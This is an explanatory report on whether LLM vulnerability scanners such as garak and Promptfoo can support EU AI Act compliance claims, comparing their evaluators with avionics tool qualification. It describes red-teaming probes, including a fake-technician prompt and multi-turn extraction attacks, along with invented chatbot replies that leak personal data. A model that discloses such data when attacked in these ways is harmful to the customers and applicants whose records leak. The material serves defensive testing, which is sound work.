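# Qualifying LLM vulnerability scanners whose results support compliance claims

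## What an LLM vulnerability scanner does and why its errors matter

An LLM vulnerability scanner sends test attacks to a large language model (LLM) or an application built on one, judges the replies, and reports the failures. The attacks are prompts designed to make the model do something its owner does not want, such as revealing a customer's address or writing malware. Security teams call this testing red-teaming. They automate it because one scan can produce thousands of replies, more than most teams could collect and read by hand.

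Engineers use the reported failures as a repair list, while compliance staff use the absence of failures to support a claim that a system meets some law or standard. The tools make that second use easy. Probes in garak, an open-source scanner from the chipmaker Nvidia, are tagged with entries from several risk catalogues and from the EU AI Act. Promptfoo, another open tool, added mappings to the AI management standard ISO 42001 in September 2025, according to its *Release Notes* (2026). The OECD's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, an entry in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, describes garak as applicable to regulatory evaluation, though the same page carries a notice that the OECD does not vet or endorse the tools it lists.

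An engineer who chases a false alarm loses ten minutes. A false all-clear in a compliance file can stay there for years.

### One attack, from prompt to score

Take a bank with a support chatbot on its website. The bank wants to know whether the chatbot leaks customer data, so it runs a probe, which is a set of test prompts aimed at one kind of failure. One of the prompts claims to come from a technician and asks for the address on the last account the chatbot opened. The scanner sends this prompt to the chatbot (the target), records the reply and passes both to the evaluator, the part of the scanner that decides whether the attack succeeded. The evaluator returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. After repeating this for every prompt, the scanner averages the labels, and the average is the attack success rate, or ASR. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write it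 as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(E) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x_i, M(x_i))$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $x_i$ is the $i$-th attack prompt, $M(x_i)$ is the reply of the target model $M$, and $E$ is the evaluator, a function that takes a prompt with its reply and returns 0 or 1. If the bank makes 200 attempts and the evaluator labels three of them 1, the ASR is 1.5%.

$N$ usually counts replies rather than prompts, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. By default, garak collects five replies per prompt. Its result rows show a pass rate, which garak's documentation defines as one minus the ASR, so a row that ends in 840/840 means that all 840 replies passed and the ASR is zero.

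In the formula, $M$ appears only inside $E$, so the target affects the score only through the evaluator's labels. A new evaluator can change the ASR even if the model stays the same. Since July 2025, Promptfoo's enterprise users have been able to change the grading rules and re-grade an old scan without running it again. Erez and colleagues applied two evaluators to the same garak prompts and replies, and the two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories. A statement that a model "has an ASR of 1.5%" is therefore incomplete without the evaluator's name.

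For some attacks, changing the evaluator $E$ changes the prompts and replies as well as the labels. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes multi-turn attacks in which one model sends the target several messages and an evaluator determines after each reply whether to continue. If the evaluator wrongly reports success at the second message, the attack stops there, and the scan doesn't test how the target would have responded to the fifth.

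Brokman and colleagues compared the late-2024 versions of four scanners and found that all of them paired attacks with evaluators in this way. The main open tools have changed considerably since. As of early December 2026, garak is at version 0.18.0 and has more than 190 probes. Microsoft's *PyRIT*, at version 1.2.1, combines a command-line scanner with a graphical interface and a Python framework for scripting attacks. Giskard's *Evals, Red Teaming and Test Generation for Agentic Systems* introduces a Python library, now at version 3.0.1, that generates attacks from a plain-language description of the target. Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI, is a command-line tool and library for testing and red-teaming LLM applications. Its latest release on 9 November was 0.125.1, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026).

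The vocabulary differs from tool to tool, which causes confusion. In garak, a "detector" is an evaluator in the sense used here, while "evaluators" are the code that tallies the results. Promptfoo's notes use the term "grading".

### Rules and models as evaluators

A rule-based evaluator compares the reply with fixed patterns. For example, garak's MitigationBypass searches the reply for keywords taken from ChatGPT's refusals and returns a hit if it finds none. Rules like this need very little computation and always give the same result for the same reply.

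A model-based evaluator passes the text to a second model. This can be a small classifier, such as one in garak that was trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples to separate refusals from other replies. It can also be a full LLM with written instructions on what counts as a success, an approach called LLM-as-a-judge.

Suppose the bank's chatbot answers the false technician: "That address stays between the bank and its customer. I can show you how to update your own." A person would read this as a refusal. But it contains neither "I'm sorry" nor "I cannot", so a rule that searches for such phrases labels the attack a success. An LLM judge told to look for a disclosed address would very probably label the attack a failure.

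Suppose the chatbot answers instead: "I'm sorry, I can't share customer records. The last letter went to 14 Mill Lane, if that helps." The rule matches the stock apology and returns 0, even though the chatbot disclosed the address. An LLM judge should catch this leak, but isn't guaranteed to.

One problem is that a refusal rule uses refusal as a proxy for the attack's failure. garak's documentation defines a hit as a reply that "does not clearly refuse the harmful request", so a harmless off-topic reply counts as a hit. The trained classifier is more flexible about wording, but it also tests for refusal.

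Erez and colleagues found a few categories in which garak's own evaluators did better than the LLM judge they tried, so it is too early to conclude that everyone should switch to LLM judges. One of these categories tests whether a model reproduces memorised text. When success means that a known string appears in the reply, an LLM judge is unlikely to do better than a string match.

Many evaluators also return a score rather than a yes or no. Those in garak return a number from 0.0 to 1.0, and PyRIT in 2024 could use a five-point scale. Someone has to choose the cut-off above which a score counts as a success, and that choice is part of $E$, just as the keyword list is.

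### False positives and misses

An evaluator can mark a failed attempt as a success or a successful one as a failure. The table uses invented numbers for 200 attempts on the bank's chatbot, of which 20 actually succeeded.

| | Evaluator returns 1 | Evaluator returns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack truly succeeded** (20) | Correct finding: 14 | Miss, or false negative: 6 |
| **Attack truly failed** (180) | False positive: 9 | Correct pass: 171 |

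Sensitivity is the share of truly successful attacks that the evaluator labels as successful, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The miss rate is the remaining 30%. Specificity is the share of truly failed attacks that the evaluator labels as failed, here 171 of 180, or 95%.

The scanner in this example reports 23 successes in 200 attempts, an ASR of 11.5%. The true rate is 10%. That looks like a respectable measurement, yet the evaluator missed almost a third of the leaks, and nine of its 23 findings are false. The two kinds of error have nearly cancelled. In general, if $p$ is the true success rate, the ASR that a scanner reports will on average be

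$$p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

and a low sensitivity can hide behind a poor specificity. An ASR that happens to land near the truth is weak evidence that the evaluator works.

Overall accuracy is no better a guide. An evaluator that returned 0 for every reply would pass every system, yet it would be right on 180 of the 200 replies, an accuracy of 90%. The evaluator in the table scores only slightly higher, at 92.5%. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* instead ranks evaluators by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of findings that are genuine, so an evaluator that never reports anything scores 0. F1 still mixes the two kinds of error in one figure, and anyone relying on a clean result needs the miss rate separately.

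Filling in such a table requires the true labels. According to the garak document, an evaluator can only be assessed by running it on replies whose correct labels people already know. An ordinary scan report doesn't include those labels, only the evaluator's own.

### Why a finding is easy to check and a clean result is not

A finding is a reported failure together with the prompt and reply that show it, so anyone who doubts it can read the transcript. When someone at the bank opens the finding about the address that "stays between the bank and its customer", they see that the reply discloses nothing and remove the finding. False positives waste time, and a scanner that produces too many will lose its users, but a careful reader can remove them one at a time. Tool makers plan for this review. For example, Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, from the documentation of an open-source toolkit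 for building AI agents, explains how to print the whole conversation behind each attack so that a person can verify the verdict.

The scanner records a miss as a pass, and the usual workflow leaves out the passes. According to garak's *Reporting*, each run produces a full report, with a row for every attempt, and a separate hit log with only the attempts scored as successful. DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)* instructs users to upload the hit log, not the full report, to DefectDojo, a platform security teams use to track vulnerabilities. The platform then turns the log's lines into findings. This is sensible for a repair list, but it means that a reviewer never sees the Mill Lane reply.

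A clean result is a report of no failures, or of fewer failures than an agreed limit. When there are no failures, the hit log is empty, so a sceptical reviewer doesn't know which transcript to check first. The reviewer could read the full report, but at half a minute per reply, the 840 replies behind a single row of garak's output would take seven hours. A reviewer who read them all would in effect replace the scanner as the evaluator and use it only to collect replies.

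Reading a sample takes less effort, but the reviewer may see none of the misses. In the table above, 177 replies carry the label 0, and six of those are misses. A random sample of 20 of these replies has a 48% chance of containing none of the six. For a given sample size, that chance rises as misses become rarer.

Misses also tend to come in clusters. If the chatbot often apologises before it leaks, the keyword rule misses every leak that follows an apology, and a hundred more similar prompts would not help. A clean result would be quite reassuring if misses were independent. With a 30% chance of missing each successful attack, the evaluator would then miss all of six real leaks less than once in a thousand scans.

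A zero can also come from attacks that were never completed or scored. garak's full report marks each attempt as not sent, answered but not evaluated, or answered and evaluated. Strands Agents excludes an attack from the ASR when the target crashed or no evaluator could score the conversation, and it prints the number excluded. Without that count, a clean result from 12 completed attempts looks the same as one from 500. The probes may also have been too weak. According to the Strands Agents documentation, "A clean run is not a safety certificate", because a pass covers only the cases and strategies that the user ran, as scored by the judge used.

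### Tool qualification

Aircraft and car makers faced a similar problem long before language models, because they also use software to check software, and when a checker misses a fault, its output does not show that anything was missed. They address this with tool qualification, which means showing that a tool can be trusted for one stated use, so that its output does not need to be checked again.

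Qualification covers only the "one stated use". Evidence that a scanner reliably spots leaked addresses in a bank chatbot's English replies doesn't show whether it recognises working malware. The need for qualification also depends on what people do with the output. If the bank's staff read every finding before acting on it, a false positive does little damage, and the scanner's specificity needs little proof. If they file a clean result without reading the replies, the claim depends entirely on the scanner's sensitivity.

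Both industries ask for more evidence when a tool's error could do more harm or when nobody is likely to catch it. Neither industry wrote its rules for LLM scanners, so applying them here is an extension, not an existing requirement. The rules are relevant to deciding when a clean result can count as evidence without a further check, and how much testing the scanner needs first.

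## Stating the compliance claim that the scan is meant to support

Tool qualification covers one stated use, so that use must be written down before anyone can test the scanner. In a compliance file, a scan is used to support a particular claim about a particular system. Writing only "we tested for data leaks with garak" is not enough, because that statement would be true even if the evaluator were faulty.

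### A recruitment assistant and its 5% limit

A software company might sell employers a recruitment assistant that sorts CVs and ranks candidates for the recruiter. The assistant also answers applicants' questions about their own applications in a chat window. For both tasks, it searches a database of all applicants' CVs, phone numbers and interview notes. An applicant who claims in the chat to be standing in for the recruiter and asks for the shortlist with contact details might get it.

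The company runs a scanner against the chat and claims that fewer than 5% of attempts to extract other applicants' data succeed. The 5% limit is invented, and no law or standard sets it. A real company might need a much lower one.

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. The company is the "provider" under the Act because it puts the product on the market under its own name. It will have to show that the assistant meets the Act's requirements.

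### From scan report to declaration

The scanner's report gives the number of attempts and how many the evaluator labelled successful. An engineer copies the result into a test record, compares it with the limit, and writes "Extraction of other applicants' data: below 5%, pass."

The test record then goes into the technical file. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the provider must write this file "in such a way as to demonstrate" compliance. Annex IV lists the file's contents, including "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

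The next step is the conformity assessment, in which someone checks the system against the Act's requirements. If the system passes, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, takes responsibility for compliance and puts the CE mark on the product. The provider must keep the file available to the authorities for ten years.

Customers also see the figure. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of cybersecurity "against which the high-risk AI system has been tested and validated". An employer who reads "under 5%" there does not see the transcripts, and learns which evaluator produced the figure only if the provider chooses to name it.

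The scanner's correctness becomes an assumption when its result is entered in the test record. The scan report shows that the evaluator *labelled* fewer than 5% of attempts successful, while the test record states that fewer than 5% *succeeded*. Nobody who handles the file later has a reason to question the difference. The person who signs the test report vouches that the scan took place and that the scanner produced the figure. The assessor compares the file with the requirements, and the declaration relies on the assessor's work. They could all do their jobs properly and the declaration could still be false if, for example, the evaluator didn't recognise phone numbers written out in words.

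Checklists can reinforce the assumption. *Article 15*, a guide to showing compliance from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no item on whether robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded". A provider can truthfully answer yes however high the evaluator's miss rate is.

Annex IV helps in one respect, because it calls for logs as well as reports, and a full log preserves any misses. A provider that keeps only garak's hit log loses those misses and probably does not meet the annex's requirements.

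### What the rules require of the testing tool

Three texts matter here besides the AI Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build products. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The AI Risk Management Framework comes from NIST, the US standards institute. None of the four contains an outright rule that a provider must validate its testing tool, though NIST's framework comes close.

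| Rule | Status | Deciding words | Must the provider validate the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from 2 December 2027 to recruitment and other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products | The Commission shall "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies" | No |
| AI Act, Article 43 | The duty to undergo assessment starts on the same dates | "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" | No |
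| AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | No, but the tool must be state of the art |
| Code of Practice | Voluntary, July 2025 | "high scientific and technical rigour" | Not by name, though rigour is hard to show otherwise |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, 2023 | Methods "to ensure valid results" | Not by name |
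| NIST framework 1.0 | Voluntary, 2023 | "Effectiveness of the employed TEVV metrics and processes" | Nearly: users should evaluate and document it |

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (European Commission, *Article 15*). Its only paragraph about measurement places a duty on the Commission, not on providers, and mentions accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity.

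That omission matters for the recruitment assistant, because data extraction falls under cybersecurity. The paragraph on robustness deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies. The next paragraph covers attacks by outsiders and lists "confidentiality attacks" among the things a provider may have to prevent. Security engineers often use "robust" to mean resistant to attack, so a provider can easily match its scan to the wrong requirement. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55.

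Article 9, on risk management, sets stricter requirements for testing. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The recruitment company therefore has to choose its metric and its 5% limit before the scan, not after seeing a result of 4.6%. A careful provider would also name the evaluator in advance, since an attack success rate means little unless the evaluator is known.

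Article 9 can sensibly be read as already requiring tool validation by implication. Under it, testing "shall ensure" compliance with the requirements, and a test that misses a third of the leaks does little to ensure compliance. But this reading doesn't specify how much validation is enough, and an authority that wanted to enforce it would have to argue from a general duty.

The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to the 2027 and 2028 dates, partly because the technical standards were late. It also exempts any high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date, unless the provider later changes its design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. For now, the Act doesn't require a claim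 that the recruitment assistant meets Article 15, although a customer can require one in a contract.

**Article 43** determines who checks the claim. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body (an independent organisation officially authorised to assess products). Of these uses, only biometric systems can currently need one. The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 16, which contains the provider's duty to go through the assessment, but not Article 43 itself.

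So the company that chose the scanner, set the limit and ran the scan also judges whether the result is good enough. An authority can later make a reasoned request for proof of conformity, and that may be the first time an outsider looks at the scan. An accredited laboratory could also check the scan independently, but Article 43 doesn't require the recruitment company to use one.

**Article 55** applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models. It is the only one of the three articles that mentions testing tools, but its "state of the art" standard compares a tool with other tools and doesn't test whether its results are correct. If every available evaluator misses a certain kind of leak, the best of them still qualifies. Erez and colleagues found that two evaluators disagreed on the same garak replies, which suggests that this is a realistic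 concern.

The Code of Practice shows these providers how they can meet Article 55. They may also comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Digital Omnibus notes that such codes carry no presumption of conformity, so following one does not by itself count as compliance. The Code's safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk and "not AI systems", so the recruitment company can't rely on it, even if its assistant runs on a model whose maker has signed the Code.

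The Code is still useful as a description of good testing. Its Appendix 3 divides rigour into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result reflects what happened in the test and not a flaw in the method. An evaluator with an unknown miss rate is such a flaw, so a developer would struggle to show internal validity without checking the evaluator.

The same appendix deals with attacks that are too weak. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it as saying that developers must use methods that minimise "under-elicitation", a failure to draw out what the model can do. They can give the model more computing time, connect it to tools, fine-tune it or improve the prompts. These methods strengthen the attack but don't change the evaluator. Stronger attacks produce more real failures,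 which a poor evaluator can also miss.

METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for company safety policies based on the Code. The template's section on evaluation standards has headings for qualified teams, adequate resources, suitable evaluations and rigorous conduct, but none for qualified tools.

**ISO/IEC 42001** sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, which includes its policies, roles and procedures. Certification covers how the organisation works, not whether a given product resists attack. The standard requires measurement methods that ensure valid results, so an auditor could reasonably ask how the organisation knows its scanner's results are valid. The organisation must also document its tooling, but this is a much weaker requirement than ensuring valid results.

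Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the EU's AI Office found ISO/IEC 42001 not fully aligned with the AI Act, and that the standard is not part of the EU harmonisation process. Promptfoo's mapping of scan results to ISO 42001 may help a company organise its evidence, but it doesn't create a presumption that the company meets EU law.

**The NIST framework** is voluntary and lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve. One is that the organisation documents the tools it used for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV in the table). Another, Measure 2.13, is that it evaluates how effective its TEVV metrics and processes are. A company that measured its evaluator's sensitivity on labelled replies would be doing what Measure 2.13 describes. However, the framework sets no minimum, so a company that made a cursory check could also cite Measure 2.13.

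### Standards still in draft

The AI Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that follows one is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers, but only once the EU's Official Journal has cited the standard. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that until then the standard is only good-practice guidance.

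CEN and CENELEC are responsible for the standards. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The quality-management standard, EN 18286, was ready in time. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October.

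The October 2025 draft of that standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), takes its definition of validation from the science of measurement. To validate something is to verify that the requirements set for it are adequate for an intended purpose. The draft gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory can also validate for measuring nitrogen in human blood serum. Likewise, an evaluator checked on memorised training text needs a new check before it is used for applicants' phone numbers. The definition does not itself create a duty to do this, but an assessor can use it to identify the missing step as validation.

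The standard closest to the recruitment company's scan, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is still a draft. According to its catalogue entry, it was submitted to CEN's members for comment on 7 May 2026. It covers the cybersecurity part of Article 15, and its verification chapter has headings for adversarial testing, confidentiality testing, red-team testing and acceptance criteria. No heading covers the validation of test tools.

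The provider should also write down that it interprets the draft's definition of a confidentiality attack as covering the applicants' phone numbers, so that the assessor doesn't have to guess. The definition's examples are the extraction of information about training data, model parameters and the system's own instructions. The phone numbers match none of these exactly, because they are in a database that the assistant searches. The definition probably still covers them, because its examples follow the words "for instance".

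ISO is developing its own series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, an overview published in 2025, helps organisations produce standardised test records for audits and regulatory submissions, according to its catalogue page. Standardising a test record does not show that the figure in it is right. Part 7 will cover red teaming.

Part 8 is more promising for scanners. It covers systems that turn text prompts into text, and ISO's abstract includes red teaming and "methods for analyzing and interpreting results". An evaluator's error rate would fit under that heading, although the abstract doesn't mention one. Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reports that Singapore proposed the standard. It is still a working draft, so no provider can rely on it yet.

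### Three strengths of claim

No rule sets the amount of validation, so it has to depend on how the claim is worded. The recruitment company could make any of three claims from the same scan report, and they need very different evidence.

**"We ran this scan."** The report is almost enough to prove this claim. The company also needs to add the details that would let someone else identify the run: the scanner's version, the probes, the evaluator and its cut-off, the exact build of the assistant, the date, and the number of attempts that the scanner completed and scored. The claim satisfies a checklist that requires completed reports, but it would be true even if the evaluator were useless, so it shows almost nothing about whether applicants' data is safe.

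Adding a number, as in "The scanner reported an attack success rate below 5%," does not make the claim stronger, because the claim still describes only the scanner's output.

The claim **"These probes succeeded less than 5% of the time"** is about the assistant, so it can be false if the evaluator misses successful attempts. Suppose the evaluator has no false positives but a sensitivity of 60%, meaning it detects 60% of successful attempts. If 7% of attempts succeed, it will report about 4.2%, and the company will record a pass. With that evaluator, the reported rate would have to be below 3% to indicate a true rate below 5%, even before allowing for chance. The company therefore needs evidence of the evaluator's sensitivity on this kind of leak, which the scan report doesn't contain.

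The claim also needs a definition of success that doesn't depend on the evaluator. For example, the company should decide in advance whether it counts if the assistant confirms that a named person applied for the job. Many applicants would think so, especially if their current employer is asking. An evaluator that searches for phone numbers and email addresses would pass that reply, and without the company's decision, nobody can determine whether the evaluator made a mistake.

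**"The system is robust to this class of attack."** This claim covers attacks that the scanner never sent. Even a perfect evaluator can't support it alone, because an evaluator only judges the replies it receives. The company would also need to argue that its probes represent the ways people might try to extract applicants' data, including long conversations, other languages and instructions hidden in an uploaded CV. It would also need a reason to think the result will hold against people who have studied the assistant and adapted to it.

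A low success rate per attempt can also look safer than it is. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success, which is within the 5% limit, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 56% chance of getting at least one leak. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than that.

The Act's wording is closest to this broad claim. Article 15 requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties", which means attackers in general, not a list of probes. However, the Act requires only an appropriate level of resilience, and Article 9 expressly accepts probabilistic thresholds, so a measured rate is a legitimate part of the case. The draft cybersecurity standard likewise offers no guarantee against all possible attacks. But the rate covers only one set of probes, so the rest of the case has to come from other evidence,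 such as access controls that stop the chat from reading anyone else's record.

The recruitment company's original sentence is ambiguous between the last two claims. "Fewer than 5% of attempts to extract other applicants' data succeed" could refer to the scanner's attempts or to everyone's. A version that a scan could support would be:

> When the named scanner sends the listed probes to this build of the assistant, fewer than 5% of the completed attempts disclose another applicant's personal data, as defined in the test plan.

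The compliance claim uses the verb "disclose", not "are labelled as disclosing", so the company can make it only if it has evidence that the evaluator recognises disclosures when they occur.

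## How avionics decides whether a tool needs qualification

The recruitment company needs evidence about its evaluator only because it plans to rely on the evaluator's labels without checking them. When aircraft makers decide whether to qualify a tool, they also start by asking whether they will rely on its output without checking it.

Avionics developers follow two documents that the American standards body RTCA issued on 13 December 2011. DO-178C covers the development and checking of software that flies on an aircraft. Its section 12.2 determines whether a software tool needs qualification and, if so, at what level. DO-330 lists what the tool's users and developers must do to reach that level. RTCA sells both documents, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and an industry user group have published free papers that describe the procedure and quote its main definitions.

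Neither document is law, but the FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts them as one way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. A company that chooses this way must follow all the parts that apply. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European regulator EASA, also refers companies to section 12.2.

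### Whether anyone verifies the output

DO-178C consists largely of objectives, such as "Source code conforms to standards", that a company seeking approval must show it has met. The most critical software has 71 objectives, according to *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015), a talk by an engineer at the avionics maker Rockwell Collins. If the authority accepts a tool's output as evidence for an objective, the company gets "certification credit" for using the tool.

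A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (FTP1055, 2020), a topic paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, breaks this rule into four steps. The forum is a joint user group of RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE.

1. If the company doesn't use the tool to show that it has met an objective, the tool needs no qualification.
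2. If the tool could introduce an error into the aircraft's software, it needs no qualification as long as someone verifies its output independently of the tool.
3. If the tool can't introduce an error but could fail to detect one, it needs no qualification as long as someone independently verifies its output *and* confirms the activity that the tool eliminates, reduces or automates.
4. In all other cases, the company must qualify the tool.

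Because of step 2, a compiler, which turns source code into the program that runs on the aircraft, usually needs no qualification. A faulty compiler could introduce a dangerous error, but the company tests the compiled program anyway, and those tests also check the compiler's output.

The condition in step 3 is hard to meet because confirming the activity itself requires looking for errors the tool did not report, usually by repeating the check another way. Another tool can sometimes do this, and DO-330 has separate guidance for that case. For the bank's scanner, someone would have to review what the scanner passed as well as its hit log.

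### Three criteria and four software levels

If a tool needs qualification, its tool qualification level (TQL) depends on how the company uses it and how critical the aircraft software is. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the FAA, quotes the three criteria in section 12.2 for classifying the tool.

**Criterion 1** applies when the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. An example is a code generator that turns diagrams into source code that nobody then reviews against the diagrams.

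**Criterion 2** applies when the tool automates a verification process, and so could miss an error, and the company also uses the result to justify cutting either a verification process the tool does not automate or a development process that could affect the airborne software.

**Criterion 3** applies when a tool, "within the scope of its intended use, could fail to detect an error", and the company does not use it to cut any work other than the check it automates. An example is a tool that checks source code against the company's coding standard.

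The software level reflects the worst effect a software malfunction could have on the aircraft. The table gives the TQL for each combination. TQL-1 is the most demanding level and TQL-5 the least.

| Software level | Worst effect of a malfunction | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error, and other processes are cut | Criterion 3: could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
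| A | Catastrophic, with loss of life | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious injuries | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | Major, with much smaller safety margins | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | Minor, such as annoyance to the crew | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

There is also a Level E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety, and tools used on it need no qualification.

Under criterion 3, the software level does not affect the tool qualification level (TQL). A code checker gets TQL-5 whether the code controls the aircraft's flight or performs a function whose failure would only inconvenience the crew. Under criterion 1, each step up in software level raises the tool's qualification level by one.

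The company proposes the tool qualification level (TQL), but its proposal isn't final. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, instructs them to check that the proposed TQL matches the tool's use and the level of the software.

### Why criterion 2 is stricter than criterion 3

The same tool can fall under criterion 2 in one project and criterion 3 in another, depending only on the credit the company claims, according to *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013), a guide by a certification consultant.

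DO-178C relies on several verification "filters", such as requirements reviews, code analysis and testing, each of which can catch errors that the others miss. A tool under criterion 3 takes over one filter and leaves the rest in place. Under criterion 2, the company also relies on the tool to justify removing or weakening another filter. An error the tool misses is then more likely to reach the aircraft, so Levels A and B require TQL-4 instead of TQL-5. At Levels C and D, where a missed error would do less harm, TQL-5 is enough for both uses.

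*Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*, a slide deck by software engineering professor Lawford, gives the example of a company that formally proves its code meets the detailed requirements and then decides it can skip the unit tests. The proof doesn't justify skipping them if it was about the source code, because it then provides no evidence that the compiler translated that code correctly. The unit tests would have provided some evidence, and testing is why the compiler needed no qualification.

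The distinction was new in 2011. The previous edition, DO-178B, divided tools into "development tools" and "verification tools", and DO-178C split the verification tools into criteria 2 and 3. Under the FAA circular, a company that wants to declare its older software equivalent to DO-178C should requalify any verification tool that now needs TQL-4. If the tool needs only TQL-5, the company can continue with its old qualification process.

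### From 14 objectives to 76

A TQL-5 tool has to meet 14 of DO-330's objectives and a TQL-1 tool has to meet 76, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software. A code generator for the most critical software is a TQL-1 tool, so it has to meet five more objectives than the software itself. The counts are only a rough guide to effort, because some objectives take far more work than others.

Lawford divides the 14 objectives into four groups, and Holloway and Graydon describe the evidence behind each one. In plain words, they are:

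| Group | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| Requirements and use (6) | It has established whether and at what level the tool needs qualification. It has written down what the tool must do. It has installed the tool correctly where people will use it. The tool does what the written requirements specify. Those requirements are correct and sufficient. The tool meets the needs of the software project. |
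| Configuration management (2) | It can identify every version of the tool and its records without ambiguity. It archives them and uses only authorised releases. |
| Quality assurance (2) | Staff followed the approved plans. An independent reviewer checked that the tool and its records conform. |
| Dealings with the authority (4) | It keeps the authority informed. The authority has agreed to the proposed method. The company has supplied the evidence. It has examined the tool's known problems for any effect on the requirements. |

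None of this requires records of how the developer built the tool. The forum calls TQL-5 "a full black box approach", which means that the company judges the tool by its inputs and outputs. The company can therefore qualify a commercial tool without the vendor's help, although Pothon acknowledges that the objective of examining known problems may be hard to meet without the vendor's data. The committee kept that objective because a known defect might reduce the credit that the company can claim.

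TQL-5 also requires less paperwork. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) explains that the company doesn't need a separate qualification plan but must include some of the same information in the certification plan for the aircraft software. This includes an overview of the tool, the evidence the company will produce, who is responsible for what, and anything unusual that may affect the qualification. One example is how the company will ensure that the tool is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. A company would have trouble ensuring this for an LLM judge that labels the same reply differently on two runs.

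TQL-4 adds 24 objectives, for a total of 38, and the tool can no longer be treated as a black box. The developer must supply requirements that describe every function of the tool, including those the company will never use, and tests that cover them all. Starting at TQL-3, the evidence must also cover the tool's source code, and the tests must run every statement in it. At TQL-2, the tests must also make each decision in the code come out both true and false, and 16 of the objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking. TQL-1 requires independence for 11 more objectives, and its tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

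### Tool operational requirements

The tool operational requirements are a written description of what the tool must do in its intended use. The company that uses the tool is responsible for this document, which needs to cover only the functions the company relies on. If a code checker has 200 rules and the company takes credit for 12, the requirements describe those 12.

A tool's operational requirements must be detailed enough to show that its output corresponds to the activity it replaces, according to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from a tool vendor. At TQL-4 and stricter levels, a further objective requires them to be complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent. DO-330's description of the matching activity omits "verifiable", and a company asked whether it could ignore the word. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Clarification of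 Objective 4 from DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0* (2020) says it could not.

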